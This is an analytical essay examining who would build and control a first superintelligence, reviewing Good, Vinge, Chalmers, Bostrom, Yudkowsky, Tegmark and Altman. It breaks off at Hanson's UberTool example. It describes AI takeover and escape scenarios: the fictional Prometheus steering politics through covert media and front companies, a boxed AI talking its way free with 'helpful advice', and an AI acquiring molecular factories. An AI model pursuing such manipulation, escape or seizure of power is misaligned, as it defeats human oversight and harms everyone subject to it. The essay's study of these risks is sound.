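# Who builds and controls the first superintelligence: the assumptions in the usual account of the technological singularity

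## The usual story of the singularity and what it assumes about its maker

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become better than people at designing machines. Each generation of machines would then build a cleverer one, and technology would advance faster than humans could follow or predict. The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. I. J. Good, a wartime code-breaker, set out the reasoning in 1959, and Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the name in 1993. The head of at least one AI company now describes the process as already under way.

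In the version of the singularity most people know, one inventor builds the first machine smarter than people, the machine improves itself, and the inventor decides what follows. Much of the debate is about whether the machine could improve itself, how quickly, and how dangerous it would be. The story depends just as much on the inventor, who gets less scrutiny. It rests on the single-controller assumption, that one identifiable maker builds the first superintelligence and directs what it does.

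Superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of systems, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An intelligence explosion is a rapid acceleration of AI progress caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and people call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes. The leading project is the company, government programme or team whose AI is most advanced at a given time, and the lag is the time a follower needs to reach the leading project's current level. Alignment means that an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend.

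### Who builds the machine in the founding texts

In 1951, before anyone had named the intelligence explosion, Alan Turing wrote that once machine thinking had started, it would probably soon outstrip human powers, and that people should at some stage expect the machines to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) reproduces the passage in a timeline of early arguments. Turing does not specify who would build the machines or lose control of them.

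The mechanism came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked beside Turing breaking German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture for IBM, Good (1959) argued that a good enough machine could design an even better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He thought that whether this led to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

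He returned to the argument in his widely quoted essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which most later writers date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion would follow, and people would never need to invent anything again.

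Retellings tend to stop there. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that they almost always leave out the essay's opening sentence, in which Good says the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. They also almost always leave out the condition at the end of the famous passage, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, an introduction from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, ends the quotation just before those words.

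The missing condition matters to who is in charge, because Good's inventor does not know how to control the machine and has to ask it. Good also does not identify the inventor. He writes of "man" and "us", and the passage names no company, laboratory or country. Barrat connects this with the problems Good had in mind, including the nuclear arms race, pollution and war, which faced everyone. Good seems to have lost his confidence later, because his long-time assistant, Leslie Pendleton, told Barrat that he changed his mind about the intelligence explosion.

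The mathematician John von Neumann used the word "singularity" in conversation in the 1950s, when discussing accelerating technology in general. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) tied the word to the creation of minds greater than human ones. Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, prepared the paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He wrote that he would be surprised if such minds appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

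Vinge lists four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers may become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks and their users may wake up as a single superhuman entity. Links between people and computers may grow so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent. Biologists may find ways to improve the human brain. Only a computer that somebody deliberately builds fits the picture of an inventor with an invention. Yet Vinge thought the internet was advancing fastest of the projects he describes and might bring on the singularity first, and the internet has no inventor who could give it orders. Enhancing humans raises a different question of control, because, as one of Vinge's informal reviewers warned, boosting the minds of individuals creates "a rather sinister elite".

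Even if somebody does build a computer that wakes up, Vinge doesn't expect the builder to control it. He thinks the event will probably surprise the researchers, who believed they were only adjusting some parameters. The kind of machine Good described would be no more humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Rules strict enough to make it safe would also make it less able, so competition would favour whoever left them out. Many groups would press ahead because the others were doing so, and laws against the research would merely ensure that someone else built the machine first.

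Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, brought the term "singularity" to a mass readership with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He forecast human-level AI by about 2030 and expected humans and machines to merge. The question of who controls the machine hardly arises in such a future, because the controller and the machine have become the same being. But that holds only for the people who merge, which leaves open who would merge first.

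The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned the idea into an argument with premises. Hutter (2012), in *Can intelligence explode*, calls the paper the first comprehensive philosophical analysis of the subject in a respected philosophy journal. Chalmers uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, exceeds the most intelligent human in intelligence by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse. He claims that AI will come, followed by AI+ and then AI++, unless a "defeater" such as a war, a ban or unwillingness intervenes. He allows centuries for AI and decades for each of the two later steps, though many enthusiasts expect them all to take far less time.

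The step from AI+ to AI++ works by induction. Let AI₀ be whoever creates the first AI+, and let AI₁ be that machine. Let δ be the ratio of AI₁'s ability to design intelligent systems to AI₀'s. Suppose that every gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. Then AI₁ can build an AI₂ that is better by a factor of δ, AI₂ can build an AI₃ that is better by the same factor, and so on. A hundredfold improvement takes log 100 / log δ generations, or 49 generations if δ is 1.1, a gain of ten per cent each time.

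To work out how long 49 generations would take, Chalmers borrows an older argument about speed from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If the first generation takes two years and each new machine thinks twice as fast as its designer, the later generations take one year, then six months, then three months. An endless series of generations would take four years in total (2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …). Chalmers does not expect the series to continue forever, because physical limits would stop it, but he thinks both speed and intelligence could go far beyond the human range in a short time.

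The whole argument depends on its middle assumption, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, and he concedes that the gains might shrink from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5. Researchers now often express the question as a number, r, which measures the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, automated AI research would speed up; at 1 it would continue at the same pace; below 1 it would slow down.

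The term in the proof that bears on control is AI₀, a placeholder for the maker. Chalmers lets it be "human or artificial", and in a later version of the argument he sets it equal to "us". The induction works the same way whether AI₀ is a government laboratory, a lone programmer or the entire profession of computer science, so a reader can accept every step without learning anything about who the maker will be.

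In one passage, Chalmers does say that the order in which machines arrive matters, but he doesn't consider who makes them. He thinks the most likely obstacle to a singularity is that people, or the machines themselves, will decline to build successors. He grants that a single AI+ with a strong wish to create something greater would be enough to overcome this obstacle if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might restrain it and prevent superintelligence.

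Chalmers mentions the makers of such machines in a footnote, where they are states. When he discussed the matter with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the American government would not try to prevent such machines, because prevention would raise the chance that a foreign power built them first. Chalmers sees four possible futures for humans: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. He prefers integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, an ending that resembles Kurzweil's.

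### The story with one maker

The clearest example of a single maker in this literature is fictional. The physicist Max Tegmark opened *Life 3.0* (2017) with "The Tale of the Omega Team", which Nautilus also published, slightly shortened, as *The Last Invention of Man*. The Omegas are a secretive group inside a larger technology company, and its chief executive picked each of them for brilliance, ambition and idealism. They joined for much the same reason that physicists joined the Manhattan Project, believing that if they did not do the work first, someone less idealistic would. Tegmark quotes Good's argument in full, including the docility condition, and the Omegas believe it. They have therefore built their AI, Prometheus, to excel at one task, programming AI systems.

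The Omegas switch Prometheus on at nine o'clock on a Friday morning, in a server room with no internet connection. It programs slightly worse than they do, but vastly faster. By ten it has redesigned itself once. By two in the afternoon its fifth version has beaten all their benchmarks, and by nightfall the tenth is ready to earn money on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small online tasks for pay. Every dollar the Omegas spend on rented computing brings back more than two. They double their money every eight hours until they are making about a million dollars a day, then hold it at that level to avoid attracting notice.

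On Sunday night the Omegas watch Prometheus's first animated film. The following Friday they open a streaming site, using invented studios in remote towns as a front. The site earns 10 million dollars a day within a month and over 100 million a day after three months. Meanwhile, they hire engineers around the world and give them research reports written by Prometheus, which each team believes came from colleagues at another site. Within two years the engineers produce the best computer hardware ever made, which the Omegas use only to upgrade Prometheus. They sell other inventions through companies whose common ownership is concealed by a team of lawyers.

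The Omegas take longer to turn their wealth into political power. Within a year of the launch, they start free news channels that lose money by design and win the trust of every political faction. After about two years, they begin to use that trust to promote a programme of seven slogans, including democracy, tax cuts, smaller armies and open borders. The programme gains ground everywhere, and its hidden purpose is to weaken every existing centre of power. Parties that adopt it win election after election with candidates selected by Prometheus. A charity, the Humanitarian Alliance, takes over the work of governments until its budget is far larger than all of theirs combined. Coups and uprisings remove the few dictators who resist. A single power now runs the planet, and Tegmark ends by asking what its plan was, without giving an answer.

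Tegmark presents this as fiction, and a later chapter of the book discusses slow takeoffs and multipolar scenarios. Still, the tale is useful because it is detailed enough to show which assumptions it depends on. No rival comes close to Prometheus for years. Nobody on the team resigns, talks or sells the code, though the chief executive has told them that governments would resort to kidnapping to get it.

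The least convincing part of the story is that Prometheus never escapes its makers' control. The Omegas admit that they cannot tell how its goals will change as it rewrites itself, so they take elaborate precautions. For instance, they run the software that transcribes recordings inside a simulated computer that lets one audio file in and one text file out, and they wipe the whole memory after each job. They even give up the market for computer games because they could not confine the code. But then they build what Prometheus tells them to build, broadcast the films it makes to most of the world, and follow its advice about which politicians to bribe. Their precautions confine its code but not its advice. Vinge had already described this weakness in 1993, when he asked his readers to imagine being held captive by masters who think a million times more slowly. Sooner or later, he argued, the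 prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set it free. Chalmers agrees that a superintelligence with access to human texts could work out how to get itself released, and Prometheus has a copy of Wikipedia and much of Facebook.

In 2015 the blogger Tim Urban published one of the most widely read popular accounts of the subject on his site, Wait But Why, and its central story also has one maker. A small start-up builds a machine, Turry, to write friendly notes in convincing handwriting. The team briefly connects it to the internet. Some weeks later everyone on Earth is dead, and Turry goes on turning matter into notes. The start-up is the first to build a superintelligence, like the Omegas, and its machine overpowers everybody, like Prometheus, but the start-up itself never gains power.

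### Five assumptions

Between them the two stories show that "whoever builds it first decides what follows" is a chain of claims. It has five links:

1. One project arrives first, by a margin that matters.
2. Its lead grows.
3. The lead becomes power over everyone else.
4. The project acts with one will.
5. The machine does what that will intends.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky are the best-known defenders of the view that one project will pull ahead of the rest. A reader can accept that view and still reject the usual story, because any one of its five assumptions can be false even if the other four are true.

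Suppose two laboratories finish their systems within a week of each other. Both systems improve rapidly, obey their makers and leave the rest of the world helpless, and both organisations stay united. There would then be two controllers of equal power. Whether a week's lead matters depends on the speed of the takeoff. It would be a very long lead for the Omegas, whose machine goes through ten versions in a day, but in a takeoff that lasts ten years, even a rival six months behind is almost level.

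A lead can also stay constant. Suppose a project stays two years ahead of its followers while each further improvement to its machine is harder than the last. There is no intelligence explosion, but the project might still use those two years to make itself unassailable, much as an army with a better rifle can win a war without improving the rifle.

The maker's lead could also grow every month without ever giving it the power to rule. However capable the system is, its owners will still need electricity, chips and the tolerance of governments that have police, courts and nuclear weapons. Tegmark's Omega Team fears this, so it hides behind front companies for years. If a government had discovered the team on the first Saturday, the team would not have lasted long, even with the best AI in the world.

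Readers are least likely to notice the assumption that the maker is united, because "the Omegas" sounds like a name for one person even though it refers to a group. The same technology could belong to a group in which the chief executive wants to govern, the engineers want to publish, the investors want to be paid and a ministry wants a weapon. The machine could still be far ahead, with a growing lead and the ability to dominate the world, and it could still faithfully do whatever the holder of the passwords intends. But the outcome would depend on who won the quarrel over the passwords, and calling the group "the maker" doesn't identify who that would be.

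When obedience alone fails, the outcome is Turry. The start-up may be as united as it likes.

Someone who gives each of the five links an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole chain about a 33% chance (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The links are not really independent. For instance, a lead that grows quickly is easier to turn into power, and a project that races to keep its lead may take less care over making its AI obedient. Still, the calculation shows that a story can be unlikely even when each part of it is likely.

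Bostrom's terms describe how the chain can end. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, whether a state, an AI or a coalition. An outcome is unipolar if one agent holds decisive power and multipolar if several do. None of these definitions depends on who built the AI. If every government on Earth merged its AI programmes under one council, the council could be a singleton without having invented anything. A runaway Turry would also be a singleton. So evidence for a unipolar outcome is not by itself evidence for the single-controller assumption, although the two often appear together.

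### Building, owning, directing and benefiting

The question of who will "have" superintelligence also combines four different relations to it. Those who build it do the research and run the computers. Those who own it hold the legal title and the claim to the profits. Those who direct it decide what it works on and for whom, and those who benefit from it live better because of what it does.

Tegmark gives these roles to different people, perhaps without meaning to. The Omegas build Prometheus, with help from thousands of employees who don't know what their data centres compute, and they direct it. The owner is presumably the Omegas' employer, whose chief financial officer knows nothing about Prometheus. The benefits reach billions of people, who live better but make none of the decisions. The poorest half of the world had earned only about 4 per cent of global income, so the Omegas' companies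 could win its loyalty, and its votes, with a modest share of their profits.

That distinction helps in reading Sam Altman's *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), the best-known recent essay to expect something other than a lone ruler. Altman, who heads OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, writes in the opening that "the takeoff has started". Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the opening in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* and criticises much of the rest. But Altman expects the singularity to happen "bit by bit", with people and machines merging slowly, on a smooth curve that looks vertical ahead and flat behind. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes the two steps he recommends. The first is to solve alignment. The second is to make superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country", and to give users a lot of freedom within broad bounds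 that society decides on.

Most of that concerns who benefits from superintelligence, and the part about users' freedom concerns who directs it. None of it changes who builds or owns it. Altman calls OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" in the same essay, and James Pethokoukis, whose newsletter carried *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, describes him as hardly a disinterested observer. His interest does not make him wrong, but the essay leaves open who would make the most important decisions. A company can rent its system to the whole world and still choose which version people get, what that version refuses to do and when to withdraw it.

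Wide access to AI also offers less protection than it seems to if some systems are stronger than others. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Altman blog on post-AGI world* asked what would stop somebody else's much more powerful AI from outplaying the commenter's own cheap, friendly one and taking the commenter's resources, perhaps by entirely legal means. The only solution the commenter could think of was that the AI open to the public might always be the strongest in existence, which the commenter said was not true even now.

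## The case that one project will pull ahead of all others

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both begin by arguing that if a machine can go from human level to far beyond it faster than a rival can catch up, a small early lead will become an enormous one. The first three assumptions of the usual account would then all be true.

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes a singleton as a world order that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its territory, such as taxation. Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form one. Much of his evidence comes from human history rather than AI. Humans have moved from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and the trend points towards a single body for the whole planet. A singleton could even be a moral code that everyone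 enforces on everyone else.

An AI breakthrough is one of several routes in that paper. A group with a decisive lead could use its better technology to stop others from catching up, and good enough surveillance might then make its rule permanent. But the hypothesis could be true even if no AI developer got far ahead. Bostrom explains why he thinks one might get far ahead in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

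### Bostrom's equation

The book treats a takeoff as a matter of effort and difficulty. Optimization power, O, is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance, R, is the system's resistance to improvement. Intelligence, I, then grows at the rate

dI/dt = O / R

where dI/dt is the intelligence gained per unit of time. Bostrom calls the expression merely qualitative until somebody specifies how to measure the three quantities. It is still useful, because it shows how much depends on whether R rises or falls.

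At first, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. The system then reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, where it begins to contribute more to its own improvement than its developers and the rest of the world combined. From then on, every gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain. In the simplest case, the machine does all the work, so that O = I, and R is constant. Then dI/dt = I/R, which has the solution I = A·e^(t/R), where A is the starting level. Intelligence therefore grows exponentially, and each doubling takes the same time.

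If the machine gets easier to improve as it gets smarter, so that R = 1/I, then dividing I by 1/I gives dI/dt = I². The solution is I = A/(1 − At), which becomes infinite at t = 1/A. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the series of ever-shorter generations that Chalmers borrowed. No real machine would reach infinity, and Bostrom expects the pattern to break down near the physical limits of computing, if not sooner.

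He also gives a numerical example. Before the crossover, a constant human effort, c, doubles the system's capability, I, every 18 months, roughly the historical pace of computing. Constant effort can produce exponential growth only if recalcitrance is already falling as 1/I. After the crossover, the machine's own effort is added to the human effort, and the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)·I. The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Capability reaches a thousand times its crossover level just under 18 months after the crossover, and the curve goes to infinity at 18 months.

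The example depends heavily on the assumption that the effort behind the 18-month doubling was constant. If that effort had grown in step with capability, the same record would imply constant recalcitrance, and the machine would improve exponentially without exploding to infinity. The philosopher David Thorstad is among those who doubt that recalcitrance would stay low.

The difference has a large effect on a race between two projects. Suppose a rival follows exactly the same curve as the leader, six months behind. If recalcitrance is constant and capability doubles every six months, the leader will always be twice as capable as the rival. On the curve in Bostrom's example, the leader is only about 26 per cent more capable than the rival when the leader reaches the crossover. By the time the leader is a thousand times more capable than it was then, the rival has reached less than four times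 the crossover level. The leader is now more than 250 times as capable as the rival, though the rival is still six months behind.

A lead in time becomes a growing lead in relative capability only if recalcitrance falls. Constant recalcitrance corresponds to returns to research effort (r) of 1, and falling recalcitrance to an r above 1. If recalcitrance rose in proportion to intelligence, the machine would gain the same amount each year and the rival would slowly catch up in relative terms.

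### Why the difficulty might fall

Bostrom expects recalcitrance to be low around the human level partly because of what he calls overhangs, resources that already exist when the machine becomes able to use them. Once the software works, its owners can buy more computers and run more copies. A program that ran on a personal computer could expand by a factor of thousands for a million dollars. Bostrom also imagines a system that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at machine speed. Within a few weeks it would master everything in the Library of Congress and know far more than any human being.

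A single missing idea could have a similar effect. If programmers get everything else right but lack one key insight for years, the machine that finally incorporates it might jump from below human level to far above it. Observers might also misjudge how close a machine is to surpassing humans. Yudkowsky, whom Bostrom quotes, says people place the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, although the two would be almost together on a scale that included mice and chimpanzees. A machine that took decades to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's a month later.

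A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, found this case for speed weak. The participant argued that the overhangs were one-off gains that people had probably used up already, so the case had to rest on a huge increase in effort. This objection is now stronger in one respect, because present-day language models learn from much of the internet during their initial training, and a later system therefore has much less left to read than the reader in Bostrom's example.

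Bostrom concedes that a large project running on expensive supercomputers could not scale up cheaply, and today's leading projects fit that description. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff more likely but does not exclude a slow one. His remaining argument is that effort will grow, first as investors and researchers join in and then as the machine takes over the work. But Katja Grace (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence 7*, a later instalment of the reading group, that most of the improvement before the crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast.

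### Takeoff speed and the length of a lead

Bostrom argues that whether one project pulls ahead depends on how long a takeoff lasts compared with the usual time gap between competing projects. He calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days, moderate if it takes months or years, and slow if it takes decades or centuries. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second had started. In a slow one, several projects would probably take off together. A moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

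To estimate typical lags, he looks at technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted for military or symbolic reasons.

| Technology | First | Second | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
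| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb fit the two-stage weapon that the Soviet Union tested in 1955 better than the simpler device of 1953.)

Bostrom concludes that lags typically range from a few months to a few years, which is longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one. But in three of the six cases the gap was four months or less, and in the other three it was at least three years. If a takeoff lasts one year, the leader's advantage depends on which group AI resembles. A rival four months behind would be two-thirds of the way through its own takeoff when the leader finished, while one three years behind would not have started.

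The same two countries also take the first two places in every row. Britain tested its first fission bomb seven years after the United States, and China did not send a person into space until 2003. On this evidence, a race might have two serious contenders and many others well behind them. A singleton would then be harder to reach than if one country were far ahead of all the others.

Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be a closer parallel to AI than weapons and rockets, which need factories. Academic researchers published two of the central ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known both since the early 1970s and kept them secret. A project can therefore be several years ahead without outsiders knowing that there is a race.

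A project may gain a decisive advantage even if its lead is shorter than the takeoff. Bostrom imagines two projects that each need a year to get from human level to strong superintelligence, with one of them six months ahead. Each takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and it can use those months to disable the rival.

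Followers can catch up with a leader by copying what has worked, but Bostrom doubts that this always closes the gap. A laboratory may fall too far behind to use the leader's discoveries, much as a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter of the rider in front. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, because its parts have no careers of their own and rivals cannot poach them. Larks, a member of the reading group, asked why a competitor with good surveillance could not run the leader's code as soon as it noticed the leader running it. Daniel Filan, another member, replied that the competitor might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that its computers might not suit the code. Both delays would matter in a takeoff of days but would not protect a leader for years.

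### Secrecy, size and collaboration

The number of people in the winning project would depend on what kind of problem AI turns out to be. If superintelligence needs only a few basic principles, a small team or even a lone programmer might supply the last one, especially if the rest of the field publishes its work. If it needs thousands of parts that people have to tune together, only a large organisation could build it. Bostrom leaves both possibilities open.

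He distinguishes the size of the group that builds the system from the size of the group that controls it. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers or building operators. The scientists who designed the bomb answered to the American military, which answered to the government, which answered to an electorate that made up about a tenth of the world's adults.

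Secrecy affects who would end up in charge. Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to a takeoff, and to use espionage, theft, bribery or force against projects abroad. They can do this only if they notice the project in time, and in 2014 he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking. Agencies could identify the most capable researchers fairly easily from their papers, degrees and conference talks. But a project that was secret from the start could use an ordinary software company as a front. Politicians might also ignore good intelligence. The physicist Leó Szilárd had to persuade Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter before President Roosevelt would look into the atomic bomb, and Roosevelt remained sceptical even after the project reached its full size.

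Countries could avoid a race by building a superintelligence together. A well-funded joint project might well finish first, particularly if its rivals had to stay small to escape detection. Bostrom mentions the International Space Station and the Large Hadron Collider as precedents, but their members joined mainly to share the cost, and nobody expected either project to determine which country would dominate the world. A country that thought it could win alone would be tempted to try, and a suspicious member might use what it learned from the joint project to speed up a secret project of its own. When Ronald Reagan offered in 1986 to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him, because the United States would not share even its milking technology.

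The usual story, with its single maker, requires that the attempt at collaboration fail.

### Whether the winner would use its lead

A decisive advantage makes it possible to take control, but people with such opportunities have sometimes not taken them. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to take over the world. Bostrom lists the things that hold human groups back and asks whether each would restrain a superintelligent AI.

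Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will not risk all its territory for a 10 per cent chance of expanding it tenfold. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would not be cautious in this way. People also refuse to do certain things whatever the benefit, and they are wary of irreversible steps because revolutions often disappoint those who start them. An AI need not share these scruples, and it might predict the consequences of such steps better.

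Conspirators have to fear each other as well. If 60 members of a group of 100 can seize power and exclude the rest, then 35 of the 60 can exclude the other 25, and 20 of those can exclude the other 15. Each of the original 100 therefore has a reason to leave the rules alone. A single AI with one set of goals doesn't face this problem.

A nuclear war of conquest would also have been terrible, even for a country that alone had nuclear weapons. With a large enough technological lead, however, a country might disarm all the others without killing anyone, or persuade their populations to give up their weapons. Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a big enough lead would be more likely than past powers to form a singleton.

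Only the last of these considerations applies equally to human rulers and machines. The others apply to an AI that acts on its own account. A company whose AI obeyed it would still have cautious shareholders and directors who distrusted one another, and the AI would carry out the orders of people with the usual inhibitions. Bostrom's argument that a lead becomes power is therefore strongest when the AI has stopped obeying its maker.

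### Why Yudkowsky expects one large jump

Yudkowsky (2013) gives more specific reasons to expect a steep takeoff in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He asks what return a machine would get by investing its intelligence in becoming more intelligent, and introduces the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The reaction's growth depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produced by splitting atoms. At a k of 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. It grew this slowly only because a few of the neutrons were released late. If k had been 1.0006 counting only the neutrons released immediately, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

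Yudkowsky then imagines three possible returns on intelligence. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle", where millions of copies of John von Neumann achieve little more than one would. If k is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the world economy, but no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. He attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated online in late 2008. If k is well above 1 and reinvestment is quick, one system improves itself so fast that the rest of the economy hardly matters. Yudkowsky defends this third case.

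Much of Yudkowsky's evidence comes from human evolution. Natural selection is slow and wasteful, and it works through random changes, without planning. If each improvement in the brain had been much harder than the last, going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* might have taken ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, but it did not. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzees', but Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference between the species lies in how the brains work. On his account, a modest series of improvements by natural selection turned an ape into an animal that builds nuclear reactors.

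Natural selection acted on intelligence from outside, with roughly steady pressure. A machine that redesigned itself would get better at the task as it became smarter, so its intelligence would grow at an increasing speed. Yudkowsky expects such a machine either to get stuck early or to break through, with few outcomes in between. The breakthrough might come from one basic discovery that allowed the machine to understand and redesign its own algorithms. But Hanson, who spent nine years in AI research, says he never saw the choice between reasonable overall designs make a huge difference.

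There also seems to be plenty of room above human level. Humans invented computer science with brains that evolved mainly to outwit other people, and most of them cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. A machine could begin by rewriting its own code and renting more computers, without waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky points out that an investment that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour is far better than one that grows by a factor of 100 in a year. Over a year, the hourly gain compounds to a factor of about 6,300.

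The evolutionary argument is suggestive, but it rests on one lineage. Yudkowsky admits that the record is hard to quantify and that the curve for engineers almost certainly differs from the curve for evolution. His account of what the machine does next is weaker. In his sketch, it works out how to predict protein structures, orders custom DNA from laboratories by email and soon has its own molecular factories. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the prediction problem in 2020, and no molecular factories followed, which shows that one step in his sketch can happen without the others. This does not refute Yudkowsky, because his AI would also have to design new machines from proteins, which is much harder than predicting their structures.

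The first project to start may also lose. Some designs could take centuries to reach superintelligence. Yudkowsky considers these irrelevant because the world will keep trying other designs until somebody finds a faster one. The project leading just before the breakthrough might therefore have no part in it.

### Whose preferences win

Yudkowsky concludes that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could mostly determine the future of life that began on Earth. The AI's makers matter because they have a chance to choose those preferences in advance, which he thinks they could do "in principle and in difficult practice". They would first have to work out how to keep the machine's goals stable while it rewrites itself, and how to put something as complicated as human values into it.

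Being ahead does not make either problem easier for a project. A highly intelligent mind can have almost any goal, and whatever the goal, it will usually seek energy, materials and the ability to protect that goal. Bostrom agrees that the winner could be the machine itself, and describes how a superintelligent agent that began as software might take control of the world. Both authors therefore doubt the fifth assumption, that the machine does what its maker intends, though they defend the first three.

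More recent versions of the argument tend to restore the fifth assumption. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the view that the first developer of superintelligence will overpower everyone else the "dominance doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to automate AI research, after which any lead would grow until the leader could neutralise its opponents with little effort. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applies the idea to the rivalry between the United States and China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, where he writes that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In a pitch deck, the AI company Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up afterwards.

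Amadori and colleagues note that the doctrine assumes operators can keep superintelligence under control. The "extinction doctrine", as they call it, largely agrees about the pace and extent of progress but denies that assumption. A government that accepts Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's reasons for haste must therefore also answer their reasons for thinking that the first superintelligence might obey no one. The claim that any gap must widen is also stronger than Bostrom's equation supports, since under constant recalcitrance the ratio between leader and follower never changes.

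### What the argument needs

For one project to pull ahead, the steep part of the takeoff has to be short compared with the project's lead over its nearest rival. The total length of the takeoff matters less, as Bostrom's example of a one-year takeoff shows, but if the steep part lasts three months, the leader has little protection from a rival one month behind. During the steep part, the returns to research effort have to stay above 1, and most of the machine's gains have to come from software or from computers it can get quickly. If every improvement required a new chip factory, rivals would have years to respond.

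The project also has to keep its gains to itself. In an alternative view contributed to Katja Grace's discussion, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano observed that new technologies usually spread, because small groups sell or lease what they invent, which is worth more when many people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. By the same arithmetic, a project that spent a hundred billion dollars would need only a 100-fold jump, so the growth of AI budgets has weakened this objection. Another participant, diegocaleiro, replied that a project might need to outmatch only the world's armies, a much smaller target than the whole economy.

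A project that sells its technology could build the most capable AI without gaining control. Grace imagines a company that sells versions of its AI to many organisations, each with its own aims. The AI might do most of the world's work without giving anyone decisive power, because its copies would work toward different aims. The argument holds only if a project keeps its best system to itself, or if the system's copies all pursue the same goals wherever they run.

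Finally, the leader has to get through the period when it is visibly ahead but not yet invulnerable. Christiano thought a firm that came to dominate the economy would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to start taking other people's. If a government seized the project in time, there could still be a single winner, but the people who built the machine would no longer control it.

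## The case that many builders will share the outcome

The economist Robin Hanson expects machines to surpass people at nearly every mental task eventually, and he thinks the world economy may then grow far faster than it does now. But he doubts that a single project could leave everyone else behind. He debated this with Yudkowsky in 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog posts. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

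Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use them to make its own toolmakers more productive, and continue in private until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

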